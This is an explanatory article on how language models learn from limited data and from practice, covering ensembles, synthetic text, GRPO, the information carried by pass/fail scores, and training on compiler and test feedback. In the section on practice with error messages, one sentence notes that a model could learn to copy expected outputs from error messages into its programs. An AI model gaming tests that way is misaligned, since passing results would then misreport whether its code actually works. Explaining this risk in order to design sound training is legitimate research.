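The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's method needs suggestions from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting enough responses took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

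Public code probably could not have taught the model when a programmer would rather not be interrupted. Whether programmers accept a suggestion shows only whether it looks right within a few seconds, not whether the code still works a month later. For longer tasks, useful feedback comes more slowly and from fewer people.

User data also favour companies that already have users. Better data efficiency lets newcomers build a working product with less data. Tucker and colleagues agree that this helps newcomers, but point out that established companies improve too and may profit more. For example, a 5% rise in use is worth much more to a company with a billion customers than to one with a thousand.

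### Repeating text and pooling models

The simplest way to get more from a fixed collection of text is to train on it more than once. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes are nearly as useful as the same amount of fresh text, but that returns are falling rapidly by around 40 passes. Repetition does not reduce the computation needed, since four passes take as much as one pass through four times as much text.

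Too many passes over the same data make a model worse. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models on datasets of 10 million to 100 million tokens. Loss on unseen text was lowest after 9 to 14 passes and then rose, although loss on the training text kept falling. By then the models were fitting quirks of the training text. Loss on unseen text began to rise sooner for larger models.

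Averaging several models' predictions in an ensemble delays the damage. The three researchers analysed a simplified kind of network in which the expected squared error of an ensemble of *E* models is

shared error + (single-model error − shared error) / E

The shared error is the average product of two models' errors on the same input, so it measures how much they err in the same direction. Averaging eight models removes seven-eighths of the unshared error. In the main case the researchers analysed, only the unshared error keeps growing with more passes over the data, so a larger ensemble can benefit from longer training. Adding models can't remove the shared error, which includes mistakes caused by all the models having the same limited text.

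Kim and colleagues estimated the fivefold data saving from heavy weight decay with ensembles by extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble they actually trained, with five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, reduced the data needed by a factor of 3.75. Running such an ensemble takes five times as much compute as running one of its members, but distillation can recover much of the benefit in a smaller model. A single 300-million-parameter model trained partly on text written by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

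The same team also tried their methods on an existing model, to improve it at mathematics. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings. The ensemble therefore appears to have needed about one-eighteenth as much data. However, more than a third of the improvement over the original settings at 4 billion tokens came from using smaller batches, so the original settings probably wasted a good deal of data.

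In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) show that the last gains in data efficiency take far more computation. They built an ensemble by repeatedly raising and lowering the size of the parameter updates during a run and saving a copy of the model at each low point, rather than training every member from scratch. Most copies were also trained to match the token probabilities of the previous copy. Held-out text was then used to set each copy's weight in the ensemble. With 100 million tokens of text, 256 passes in total made training about 12 times as data-efficient as a standard run, and 960 passes made it 12.9 times as efficient. Nearly four times the computation thus improved data efficiency by less than a tenth. The larger version processed 96 billion tokens, 74 times the roughly 1.3 billion fresh tokens a standard run would need for the same result.

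### Synthetic documents

Developers can also have a model write more text. In their work on bootstrapped pretraining, Yang and colleagues did this with a text generator trained only on the original collection. They searched the collection for pairs of related documents, such as a research paper and a program that implements it, and trained a model to write one document of a pair after reading the other. This model then wrote new companions for documents throughout the collection, and the final model trained on the real and synthetic text together. Ordinary pretraining treats documents separately, so it makes little use of what related documents have in common. The synthetic companions add some of that information to the training text.

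A 3-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens of real text, repeated twenty times to fill a 200-billion-token budget, averaged 47.7% on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the average by 2.3 points. Using 200 billion distinct real tokens raised it by 5.5 points over the same baseline, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having twenty times as much real text. In a run five times larger, the share was 48%, but the team didn't have enough distinct text for a twentyfold comparison, so the model with more real text had only about ten times as much.

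These comparisons match the number of tokens in the final training run. They leave out the search for pairs, the training of the model that wrote the documents, and the writing itself. An automated check also found factual errors in 15% of the synthetic documents from the smaller experiment, compared with 2% of real ones. In one case, a real post about San Diego coffeehouses criticised the baristas at one café, and the synthetic article called that café the best in the city.

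Another approach is to rewrite each document many times. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) used an existing 8-billion-parameter model to write 32 versions of each of 164,000 web documents. Training on these mixed with the originals was as effective as training on 1.48 times as much real text. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64, and inserting explanations of how each passage leads to the next raised it to 1.80. The simple rewrites averaged 708 tokens each, about 3.7 billion in total, and helped as much as 96 million more tokens of real text would have.

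The rewriting model had learned from far more than the 200 million tokens in this experiment, so its text may have included outside knowledge. The team argues that this doesn't fully explain the gains, because a student model five times larger gained more from the synthetic text. A direct test would require training the rewriting model on the same 200 million tokens, but a model trained on so little can't reliably follow instructions.

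### Training first on artificial patterns

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, began training models on data that contained no language. They generated sequences from a 12-by-12 grid in which every cell holds one of ten values and changes at each step according to its neighbours. A small network set the rule for these changes, with new random parameters for each sequence. To predict the next token well, a model had to infer the rule from the earlier tokens, a skill that is also useful for reading text.

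Training a model on 164 million tokens of these patterns before ordinary pretraining led to up to 6% lower final perplexity, a measure of how many tokens the model is in effect choosing between. The model also reached the standard model's final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of real text.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced a 5.4% gain over ordinary training from training on patterns before text, then found that it depended on the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training. Smaller starting values improved both methods but helped ordinary training more, and the difference between them disappeared. With total computation fixed, training on patterns first never gave a lower loss than training only on text, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million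 tokens. Adding the patterns as an extra stage did help before training on 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but not before a billion. Models also lost what they had learned from the patterns once language training began.

Lee and colleagues tested models of up to 3 billion parameters, several times larger than those in the later study, so the method may still help at larger scale. For now, it looks useful mainly when a model is trained on about as much language as a child hears.

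### Practice inside a learned simulator

A program that is learning to take actions can get a lot of practice from a little real experience. It trains a network to predict what happens after each action, then tries out actions on this network instead of in the world.

EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) plans each move with its simulator by sampling a few possible actions, predicting where they lead and searching the promising ones further. It also reanalyzes old play with its latest network to learn more from the same experience. The standard test allows 100,000 decisions in each Atari game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, the program's mean score across games was 2.43 and its median was 1.29. It still did badly at some games in which rewards come only after long sequences of actions.

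Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. The researchers trained a video simulator on 2,500 hours of recorded human play, including the mouse and keyboard actions, and the program then practised inside the simulator. It was the first program to learn to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, a task that takes thousands of actions, though it succeeded in fewer than one in a hundred attempts. It clearly outperformed earlier programs that had imitated a hundred times as much recorded play. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included the actions, the simulator still learned most of what it needed to predict their effects. This is encouraging for robotics, where video is much easier to get than motor commands.

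A simulator reduces how much real experience a program needs, but not how much it has to practice. If a program learned the rules of chess from a hundred real games, it could play the rest of AlphaZero's 44 million games in its own simulator, but it would need at least as much computation as AlphaZero did.

### How far the gains combine

Some of these savings can be combined. Kim and colleagues estimated a factor of 2.29 for heavy weight decay alone and 5.17 when ensembles were added. In the 2026 study, Kim and colleagues found that ensembles also improved when their members trained on rewritten documents. The estimated limit of these ensembles' loss was at least 0.12 lower than that of ensembles trained only on real text.

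The benefits of other methods overlap. In self-distillation, a new model trains on text generated by an earlier model of the same design. This improved a single model, but an ensemble of such models had an estimated limit of 3.32, against 3.31 for an ordinary ensemble, probably because self-distillation already has much the same effect as averaging two models.

If the 12.9-fold data saving from repeated training and the 1.80-fold saving from synthetic text multiplied in full, the combined saving would be about 23-fold. Nobody has shown that they do, and even a 23-fold saving would barely narrow the gap between machines and people, but it would matter commercially. If demand for text doubles each year and the stock grows by 3%, a tenfold saving would postpone a shortage by about three and a half years, ignoring the extra computation. Most of the evidence comes from collections of 100 million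 or 200 million tokens, so applying these savings to trillions of tokens is an extrapolation.

Computation can replace data when the existing data determine the answer and the difficulty is working it out. The rules of chess determine which positions are won, so a program can discover good play without more information. But if a word in an ancient language survives in only one fragment, analyzing that fragment further won't reveal what else the word could mean.

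Robots can practise physical skills in a simulator, but they still need data from the real world. A simulator trained on recordings of a robot folding dry towels may be wrong about how wet ones behave, and a robot that practises in it will learn from those errors. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it favours any action that the simulator wrongly predicts will succeed. Developers can correct the errors by testing the learned skill on a real robot, adding the failures to the recordings and retraining the simulator. Each round may need far fewer real trials than learning without a simulator would, but the retraining can't start until those trials are done. Waymo trains its driving system on billions of simulated miles, and its cars have also driven about 200 million real ones.

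## How much a machine learns from one practice attempt

Once a robot has run out of useful recordings, or a language model can't learn much more by imitating text, it has to practise. How long the practice takes depends partly on how much it can learn from each attempt. Information theory sets an upper limit on this, and the limit is low when attempts are scored only as pass or fail.

### Bits from an answer and bits from a score

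In information theory, a message with probability *p* carries −log₂(*p*) bits, so more surprising messages carry more information. The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, the name of a card drawn from a shuffled 52-card deck carries about 5.7, and a message that was certain carries none.

Suppose a model has to fill in the last token of a sentence and gives the right token a probability of *p*. This is also its pass rate, because it is how often the model would succeed by guessing. In pretraining the model sees the right token, so the example carries

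−log₂(p) bits

In reinforcement learning the model guesses and finds out only whether the guess was right. A success carries −log₂(*p*) bits and happens with probability *p*. A failure carries −log₂(1 − *p*) bits and happens the rest of the time. The average attempt therefore carries

H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

This never exceeds one bit, which it reaches at a pass rate of 50%.

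| Pass rate | Bits from seeing the answer | Average bits from a pass-or-fail score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |

An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has a pass rate of about 1 in 100,000. At that rate, seeing one answer provides as much information as about 92,000 scored guesses. Almost all the information from guessing comes from the rare successes, so the learner learns almost nothing for long stretches and then gets one large correction.

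Above a 50% success rate, a score gives a model more information than the correct answer does, because the model already expects that answer and is surprised mainly by its occasional failures. But this range is a small part of the way to competence. Going from a success rate of 1 in 100,000 to 50% takes almost five tenfold improvements, while going from 50% to certainty takes one doubling. If each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, a learner that starts from nothing uses nearly all its computation at success rates where a score provides far less than one bit of information.

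Every token of a worked solution carries some information, while a pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit for the whole attempt, so the difference grows as answers get longer.

### How group-based reinforcement learning uses the scores

Many developers train language models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure's four steps.

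1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, often 16.
2. A verifier scores each attempt, for example 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average score, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The program changes the parameters so that every token in an attempt with a positive advantage becomes more probable, and every token in an attempt with a negative advantage becomes less probable. A limit on how much any token's change can count stops one batch from moving the model too far.

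If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 3.87 and each failure's is −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect.

If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a 1% pass rate, the chance of this is 0.99¹⁶, or about 85%. At 0.1%, it is 98%. Khatri and colleagues usually trained on batches of 48 problems with 16 attempts each. A model with a 1% pass rate on every problem would learn nothing from about 41 of the 48 groups, although it would have written up to 14,000 tokens for each attempt.

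Easy tasks waste attempts in the same way. At a pass rate of 99%, about 85% of groups contain only successes. Khatri and colleagues excluded groups with identical scores from the update, and stopped using a problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts. AlphaZero mostly avoided this waste by playing against itself, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the chance of winning near the level where a result is most informative.

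GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it doesn't single out the step that led to success. It can still discourage bad habits by comparing attempts. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) shows that a habit becomes more common if it appears in a larger share of a group's successes than of its failures, and less common if the reverse is true. Suppose a pointless detour appears in 2 of 4 successful attempts (50%) and 9 of 12 failed ones (75%). The update discourages the detour even though half the successes contain it.

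### Ord's argument that reinforcement learning is inefficient

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information pretraining and reinforcement learning can extract from the same amount of computation. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, which is the most a model can learn from each token of text. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits, and late in pretraining it falls to about 3. Ord checked this last figure against rough numbers for GPT-4. A trillion parameters can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and the model trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which comes to 3 bits of storage per token.

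A reasoning model gets far less information per token. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, wrote about 12,000 tokens per problem on a competition mathematics test, and a later version wrote 23,000. A pass-or-fail score at the end therefore gives the model less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For software and research tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that each attempt needs about a million tokens, which would give the model less than one bit per million.

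Ord estimates the loss of information at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Dividing 3 bits per token by these rates gives factors of 30,000 for the mathematics problems and 3 million for the longer tasks, so his range is rough. It also doesn't account for chips being less efficient at writing tokens one after another than at processing finished text. In a typical run by Khatri and colleagues, 64 of the 80 chips were used only to generate attempts.

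Ord points out several weaknesses in the argument. The figures are upper limits, and a model may learn much less from either kind of training. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty internet comment is of very little use. Developers can also get more than one bit from an attempt, for instance by giving partial credit.

Written feedback can carry much more information than a score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of written comments could carry 17,600. Most of those bits would be about phrasing, so the useful amount is much smaller. Still, an error message that identifies the faulty line of a program clearly carries more information than the word "failed". Distillation also avoids the limit of a single score, because the teacher model supplies a target for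 every token.

Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning succeeds anyway by giving up breadth. DeepMind's early game-playing programs became superhuman at individual games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, improves a model on thousands of subjects that its developers never thought about. Ord expected models that rely more on reinforcement learning to improve mainly at the tasks they practise.

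### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning on long attempts works better than its information per token suggests. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 16% to 33%. Training took 200 updates of 8,192 attempts each, and the scores from all 1.6 million attempts could carry at most 1.6 million bits. At Ord's three bits per token, about half a million tokens of text carry as much information, which is the length of four or five novels. Nobody would expect training on that many more novels to double a model's score in a mathematics competition.

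This is probably because pretraining and practice provide different kinds of information. Pretraining teaches a model about everything in the text, and only a small part of this affects whether it can solve an equation. A pass-or-fail score carries very little information, but all of it concerns success at the task. A pretrained model that already knows most of the mathematics may need only a small correction, which would explain why tens to thousands of updates can transform it.

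Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, measured how small the correction can be. They froze a model of about 7 billion parameters and trained 13 additional numbers, which take up 26 bytes and shift the model in directions fixed in advance. Training these numbers with reinforcement learning raised the model's success rate on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on example solutions reached only 83%, and fine-tuning generally needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning.

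Some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form, since the untrained model scored 88% on the same problems in another evaluation in the paper. The results on six harder sets of mathematics problems are more convincing. Training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion parameters raised it to 55.2%. Thirteen numbers can't store much mathematics, so most of the ability must have been in the model already.

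Another way to test the explanation is to fine-tune a model on its own successful attempts. This gives it a target for every token, so it should easily beat reinforcement learning if the quantity of information is all that matters. In an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then levelled off, while reinforcement learning kept improving it and overtook fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model learned to copy everything in a successful attempt, including the invalid steps, and had no failures to compare it with. Other researchers have found less difference between the two methods' results, so this is good evidence that the quantity of information isn't all that matters, but not that reinforcement learning always works better.

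A few bits of information are enough only when the model is already close to having the skill. A model with random parameters could not learn English from pass-or-fail scores, because it would almost never pass and would have far too much to learn. Developers therefore often train the model further on examples that resemble the practice tasks, which raises its pass rate before practice begins. The quality of pretraining also matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after extensive reinforcement learning better than it predicted performance just before it.

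Practice is also narrower than pretraining, which can weaken other skills, as Ord expected. After Cheng and colleagues trained a model by practice on mathematics alone, its score rose from 54% to 66% on a planning test but fell from 31% to 23% on a test of using software tools and from 66% to 60% on following instructions. Fine-tuning to imitate 40,000 worked mathematics solutions did more harm, lowering the tool-use score to 4% and the instruction-following score to 22%.

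### Bits per trial in animals

How fast an animal learns also depends on how well the task fits what the animal starts with. In *Learning, fast and slow*, Meister (2022) estimated how many bits animals gain from each rewarded trial. An animal that learns which of *n* actions is right in each of *m* situations gains *m* log₂(*n*) bits in total, and one that only partly succeeds gains fewer.

Animals learn roughly one bit per trial in natural tasks like finding a route, escaping from a box or recognizing danger. After about ten rewards, mice in a labyrinth learn a route that takes about 9 bits to specify. A cat shut in a puzzle box may try several hundred actions before it finds the one that opens the door, so the solution takes about 8 bits to specify, and the cat masters it after 5 to 20 successes. A rat or mouse learns one bit from one trial when it learns to fear a sound after a single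 shock.

Common laboratory tasks give very different results. In one, a mouse sees a pattern on the left or right of a screen and has to turn a wheel to match. After about 10,000 trials it is right 85% of the time. By Meister's formula it has learned 0.78 bits, or less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per trial. The task has only two situations and two actions, so complexity can't explain the slow learning. Meister suggests that a mouse finds a link between patterns and wheels so implausible that it needs far more evidence to accept it, or that its brain first has to develop a useful way of representing the patterns.

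Morris and colleagues' 13 numbers hold at most 208 bits, and training on GSM8K took 90,000 attempts, so the model kept at most about 0.002 bits per attempt. In a crude comparison, that upper limit is about 30 times the rate of the mouse at its wheel and several hundred times below the rate of the mouse in the labyrinth. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the animals learn per attempt, because Meister counts only rewarded trials, and a mouse exploring a maze also learns from what it sees on unrewarded runs. A model that learns only from its final score does not use that kind of information.

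### How far practice takes a model, and how fast

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each an hour's work by one AI chip, to find out how performance rises with practice. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. They tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, and fitted this curve to its pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

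*C* is the computation spent on practice, and *R₀* is the pass rate at the start. *A* is the ceiling that the pass rate would approach with unlimited practice. *C_mid* is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. With *B* = 2, a model has made 10% of its gain at a third of *C_mid*, 90% at three times *C_mid* and 99% at ten times *C_mid*. Going from 90% to 99% takes more than twice as much computation as reaching the first 90%.

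In the longest run, an S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 and put the ceiling at 64.5%. A power law, the kind of curve researchers use for pretraining, put the ceiling at 100% when fitted to the same data. The fits leave out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate climbed quickly. They are therefore weak evidence that the S-shape comes from the amount of information in each score, which is low at the start, highest in the middle and low at the end.

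The researchers first changed one part of a standard recipe at a time. Computing the final layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, because the chips generating the attempts and the chips updating the model then computed closer probabilities for each token. A different update formula and larger batches also raised the ceiling. Allowing attempts of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A much larger model surpassed the small one's performance with a sixth of the practice computation.

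Other choices mainly affected speed. These included how to average over tokens, how to scale the advantages, and whether the chips that generated attempts had to wait for each update to finish.

The division became less clear when the team combined the best choices and then undid them one at a time. Most of these versions reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Even the more precise arithmetic now made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped a larger one. Whether a choice moves the ceiling evidently depends on the other choices it is combined with. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists data, verifier quality and context length as factors that can move the ceiling, and the update formula as one that affects speed. That classification fits the later tests better than the earlier ones.

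Estimates of the ceiling are also unreliable unless a run is long enough to approach it, according to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. Cheng and colleagues fitted both the S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computation to their first 200 updates, and the two were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to 350 updates, a model practising only mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, which has no ceiling, while one that also practised programming levelled off. For the second model's score on a programming test, the fitted ceiling was 48.5% when the researchers measured computation in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted updates. A fitted ceiling applies to one recipe, model and set of tasks, and is weak evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning in general.

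### New skills or more reliable old ones

Practice can make a model succeed more often without enabling it to do anything new. Researchers check for this with Pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If practice only makes existing solutions more frequent, the original model should catch up given enough attempts. Cheng and colleagues gave their 14-billion-parameter model 1,024 attempts at each problem, both before and after it practised mathematics.

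| Test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 36.7% | 46.0% | 100% | 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

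Success in one attempt rose on every test, but the range of problems the model could solve at all grew on some tests and shrank on others. The AIME results deserve little weight because each competition has only 30 questions, and the changes come from two questions in each year. On three of those four questions, the better model found the answer only one to three times in 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would do about as well. GPQA questions are multiple choice, so 1,024 varied guesses will nearly always include the right answer. BoxNet is stronger evidence that practice can extend what a model solves, because the original model rarely succeeded and the increase was large.

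Practice can also remove an ability. When the team added programming problems to the training, the model's one-attempt success on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but it never solved 22 problems that the original model had solved. The original model solved one of these in 375 of 1,024 attempts, while every program the trained model wrote for it was too slow. On another problem, the model went from no successes before training to 74 after.

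Cheng and colleagues also had a language model sort solutions by strategy. On average, 16 attempts at a question used 3.24 different strategies before mathematics practice and 2.66 after. Yet 12.7% of the later attempts used a strategy that hadn't appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. On one programming problem, all 16 original attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the later ones used a faster search. This doesn't prove the strategy was new, because the original model might have used it if given more attempts. The researchers' theory attributes both wider and narrower coverage to changes in how often a model uses strategies it already has.

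That theory is almost certainly right for facts. A model can't learn someone's birthplace from a score if it never guesses the right place. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning helped models recall facts in a few attempts, but that the advantage shrank as the number of attempts approached 256.

Procedures are different because a model can build them from parts. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model on an artificial language in which certain strings of letters shorten to a single letter. Pretraining covered only single steps, such as shortening "ae" to "c" or "bc" to "a". The model then practised reducing long strings to one letter within 256 tokens, and was scored only on the final result. On the two hardest levels, the ordinary method needed more tokens than the limit allowed, and the model before practice solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each.

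After reinforcement learning, the model could solve hard problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine steps, for example by shortening "bae" directly to "a". These shortcuts became common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single steps by about update 12,500. Although the model's pass rate on the hard problems started at zero, it could discover the shortcuts on the 60% of practice problems that were easy enough to solve without them. The practice material didn't include the two hardest levels.

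A model can gain a new skill on long tasks by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after practice on tasks that take many turns, such as writing and correcting a program. The practised models completed more tasks, regardless of how many attempts the researchers allowed. But when both versions of a model faced the same situation partway through a task, the practised version chose the better next action only 47% of the time in programming and 43% in a simple game.

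The practised model's strength was recovering from mistakes. After the researchers inserted a wrong move, it made the better choice in about two-thirds of cases and went on to finish 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original model. Recovering uses up turns, so the advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers allowed only a few. The original model assigned fairly high probability to the practised model's individual actions, but not to the complete sequences.

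If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. If practice raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it completes the task 12% of the time. One could call this reweighting, since the original model could already do every step, but people using that model would almost never have seen it finish the task.

What a machine can learn from practice therefore depends a great deal on whether the scores reward partial progress. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that a small model produced in about 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, 92% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success. Training failed when only the complete behaviour earned a score. When partial progress also earned credit, the same model learned to produce the complete behaviour nearly half the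 time.

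## Automatic feedback from compilers and tests

A computer can check much of a programmer's work without a person's help. The checks often take only seconds, and many report what went wrong as well as whether the program passed. This makes programming one of the easiest subjects for giving a language model millions of practice attempts. What the model learns depends on what each check establishes.

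### Four kinds of check

Automatic feedback is any information about an attempt that comes from a program instead of a person. For code, there are four main kinds. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, and rejects programs that break the rules of the language. A unit test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the right answer. A timing run measures how long the program takes. A formal proof is a logical argument that the program meets a precise specification on every permitted input, and software called a proof checker can verify each step.

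*RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a programming competition. The program receives two whole numbers, *m* and *n*, and must find the largest possible remainder when *a* is divided by *b*, where *m* ≤ *b* ≤ *a* ≤ *n*. The model's first program printed half of *n*, rounded down, whenever *m* was no more than about half of *n*. This is right for odd *n* but one too high for even *n*.

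A compiler would accept this program because it is well formed. The program gives the right answer on three of the problem's four sample cases and fails only for *m* = 8 and *n* = 26, where it prints 13 instead of 12. Without that case, it would have passed all the sample tests despite being wrong.

The model's second program looped through the numbers from *m* to *n*. It was correct, but it would have taken about two minutes on one of the sample cases, so it exceeded the time limit. The third program was correct and fast.

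No set of tests could establish that the third program is always right, because values of *m* and *n* up to a billion allow about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, but a proof can cover them all. When *a* is divided by *b*, the remainder is at most *a* − *b* and at most *b* − 1. These limits add up to *a* − 1, so the remainder can't exceed half of *n* − 1. If *m* is small enough, dividing *n* by the first whole number above *n*/2 reaches this limit, rounded down. For example, dividing 26 by 14 leaves 12. If *m* is larger, the best choice is to divide *n* by *m*, which leaves *n* − *m*. A proof checker could confirm this argument, but it couldn't confirm that the specification describes what the user wanted. For example, the slow second program also meets the specification.

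### Practice with error messages

Training on automatic feedback follows the usual cycle of task, attempt, score and update. The training software scores an attempt by running the model's program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can't do damage.

Gehring and colleagues let the model correct its work within each attempt. They used 12,659 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and allowed up to three programs per attempt. After each program, the sandbox ran a few public tests. If any failed, the error messages were added to the prompt and the model tried again. Once a program passed the public tests or the model had used all three tries, the sandbox ran the last program on a larger set that included private tests. The reward was 1 if the program passed every test and −1 if it didn't, minus 0.2 for each reply without valid code. The error messages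 contain the expected outputs, so without private tests a model could learn to copy those outputs into its next program.

The update compared each score with a second network's prediction, whereas GRPO would compare it with the group's average. An 8-billion-parameter model went through 12,000 updates of 256 attempts each, or about 240 attempts per problem. This took around 20 hours on 288 GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model took about the same time on 2,304 GPUs.

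The table gives the share of 165 unseen problems that each model solved when allowed three programs per problem. The model could write the programs independently and submit one, or write them in sequence and see error messages between attempts.

| Model | Independent, before training | With error messages, before | Independent, after training | With error messages, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 11.8% | 10.5% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
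| 70 billion parameters | 26.2% | 27.5% | 30.3% | 40.1% |

Before training, the error messages hardly helped, and the models often returned the same faulty program. Practice taught them to use the messages. When the researchers swapped in messages from unrelated problems, the trained models repaired far fewer programs. A version of the smaller model that practised without error messages reached only 10.9%, about where it began. The researchers also fine-tuned both models to imitate successful conversations, drawn from a set of 313,639, but neither improved on the unseen problems.

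The smaller model became slightly worse at writing programs without feedback, so it had learned to correct its work but not to get it right the first time. Outside programming, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that ordinary training over two turns improved the second answer but barely changed the first. This matters less for programmers, who can run a compiler whenever they like, than for people who want a good essay straight away. Song and colleagues improved first answers by training the model to produce its corrected answer before seeing any criticism. Training it to predict the criticism also helped.

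### Turning an error message into a correction

An error message reporting a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it could show a model what to change, but ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the score.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, found a way to use it. The model first writes a program, and the sandbox returns an error message. The same model then receives the problem again with the message added, along with a correct program if another attempt in the group produced one. It doesn't write a new answer. The training software uses it to recalculate the probability of each token in the original program, and gives each token the advantage

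log(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

If adding the error message to the context lowers a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.06, the token's advantage is −2.3, and the update makes it less likely. If the message doesn't change the token's probability, the advantage is zero. The software also calculates advantages for the most likely alternatives at each position, so the update can raise the probability of a better token as well as lower that of a bad one.

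In one demonstration, a model wrote a function that returned the numbers from 1 to *n*, and the feedback was that it should leave out *n*. This feedback changed the probabilities mainly at the tokens that set the end of the range, whereas GRPO would have penalised every token in the function equally. Recalculating probabilities is much faster than writing another attempt, so the method adds little to training time.

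The team tested this on 131 recent competition problems from LiveCodeBench v6. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 27.9% to 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% using GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. With both methods, the model trained on the same problems it was scored on, using a random half of the tests for training and the full set for the final scores. The results therefore show how quickly the model learned those problems with each method, and are weaker evidence about new ones.

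The error messages accounted for only part of the gain. After 60 updates, a version given only error messages scored 39.9%, one given only correct programs from the same group scored 42.6%, and one given both scored 48.3%. The messages seem most useful when the model is also given a working solution.

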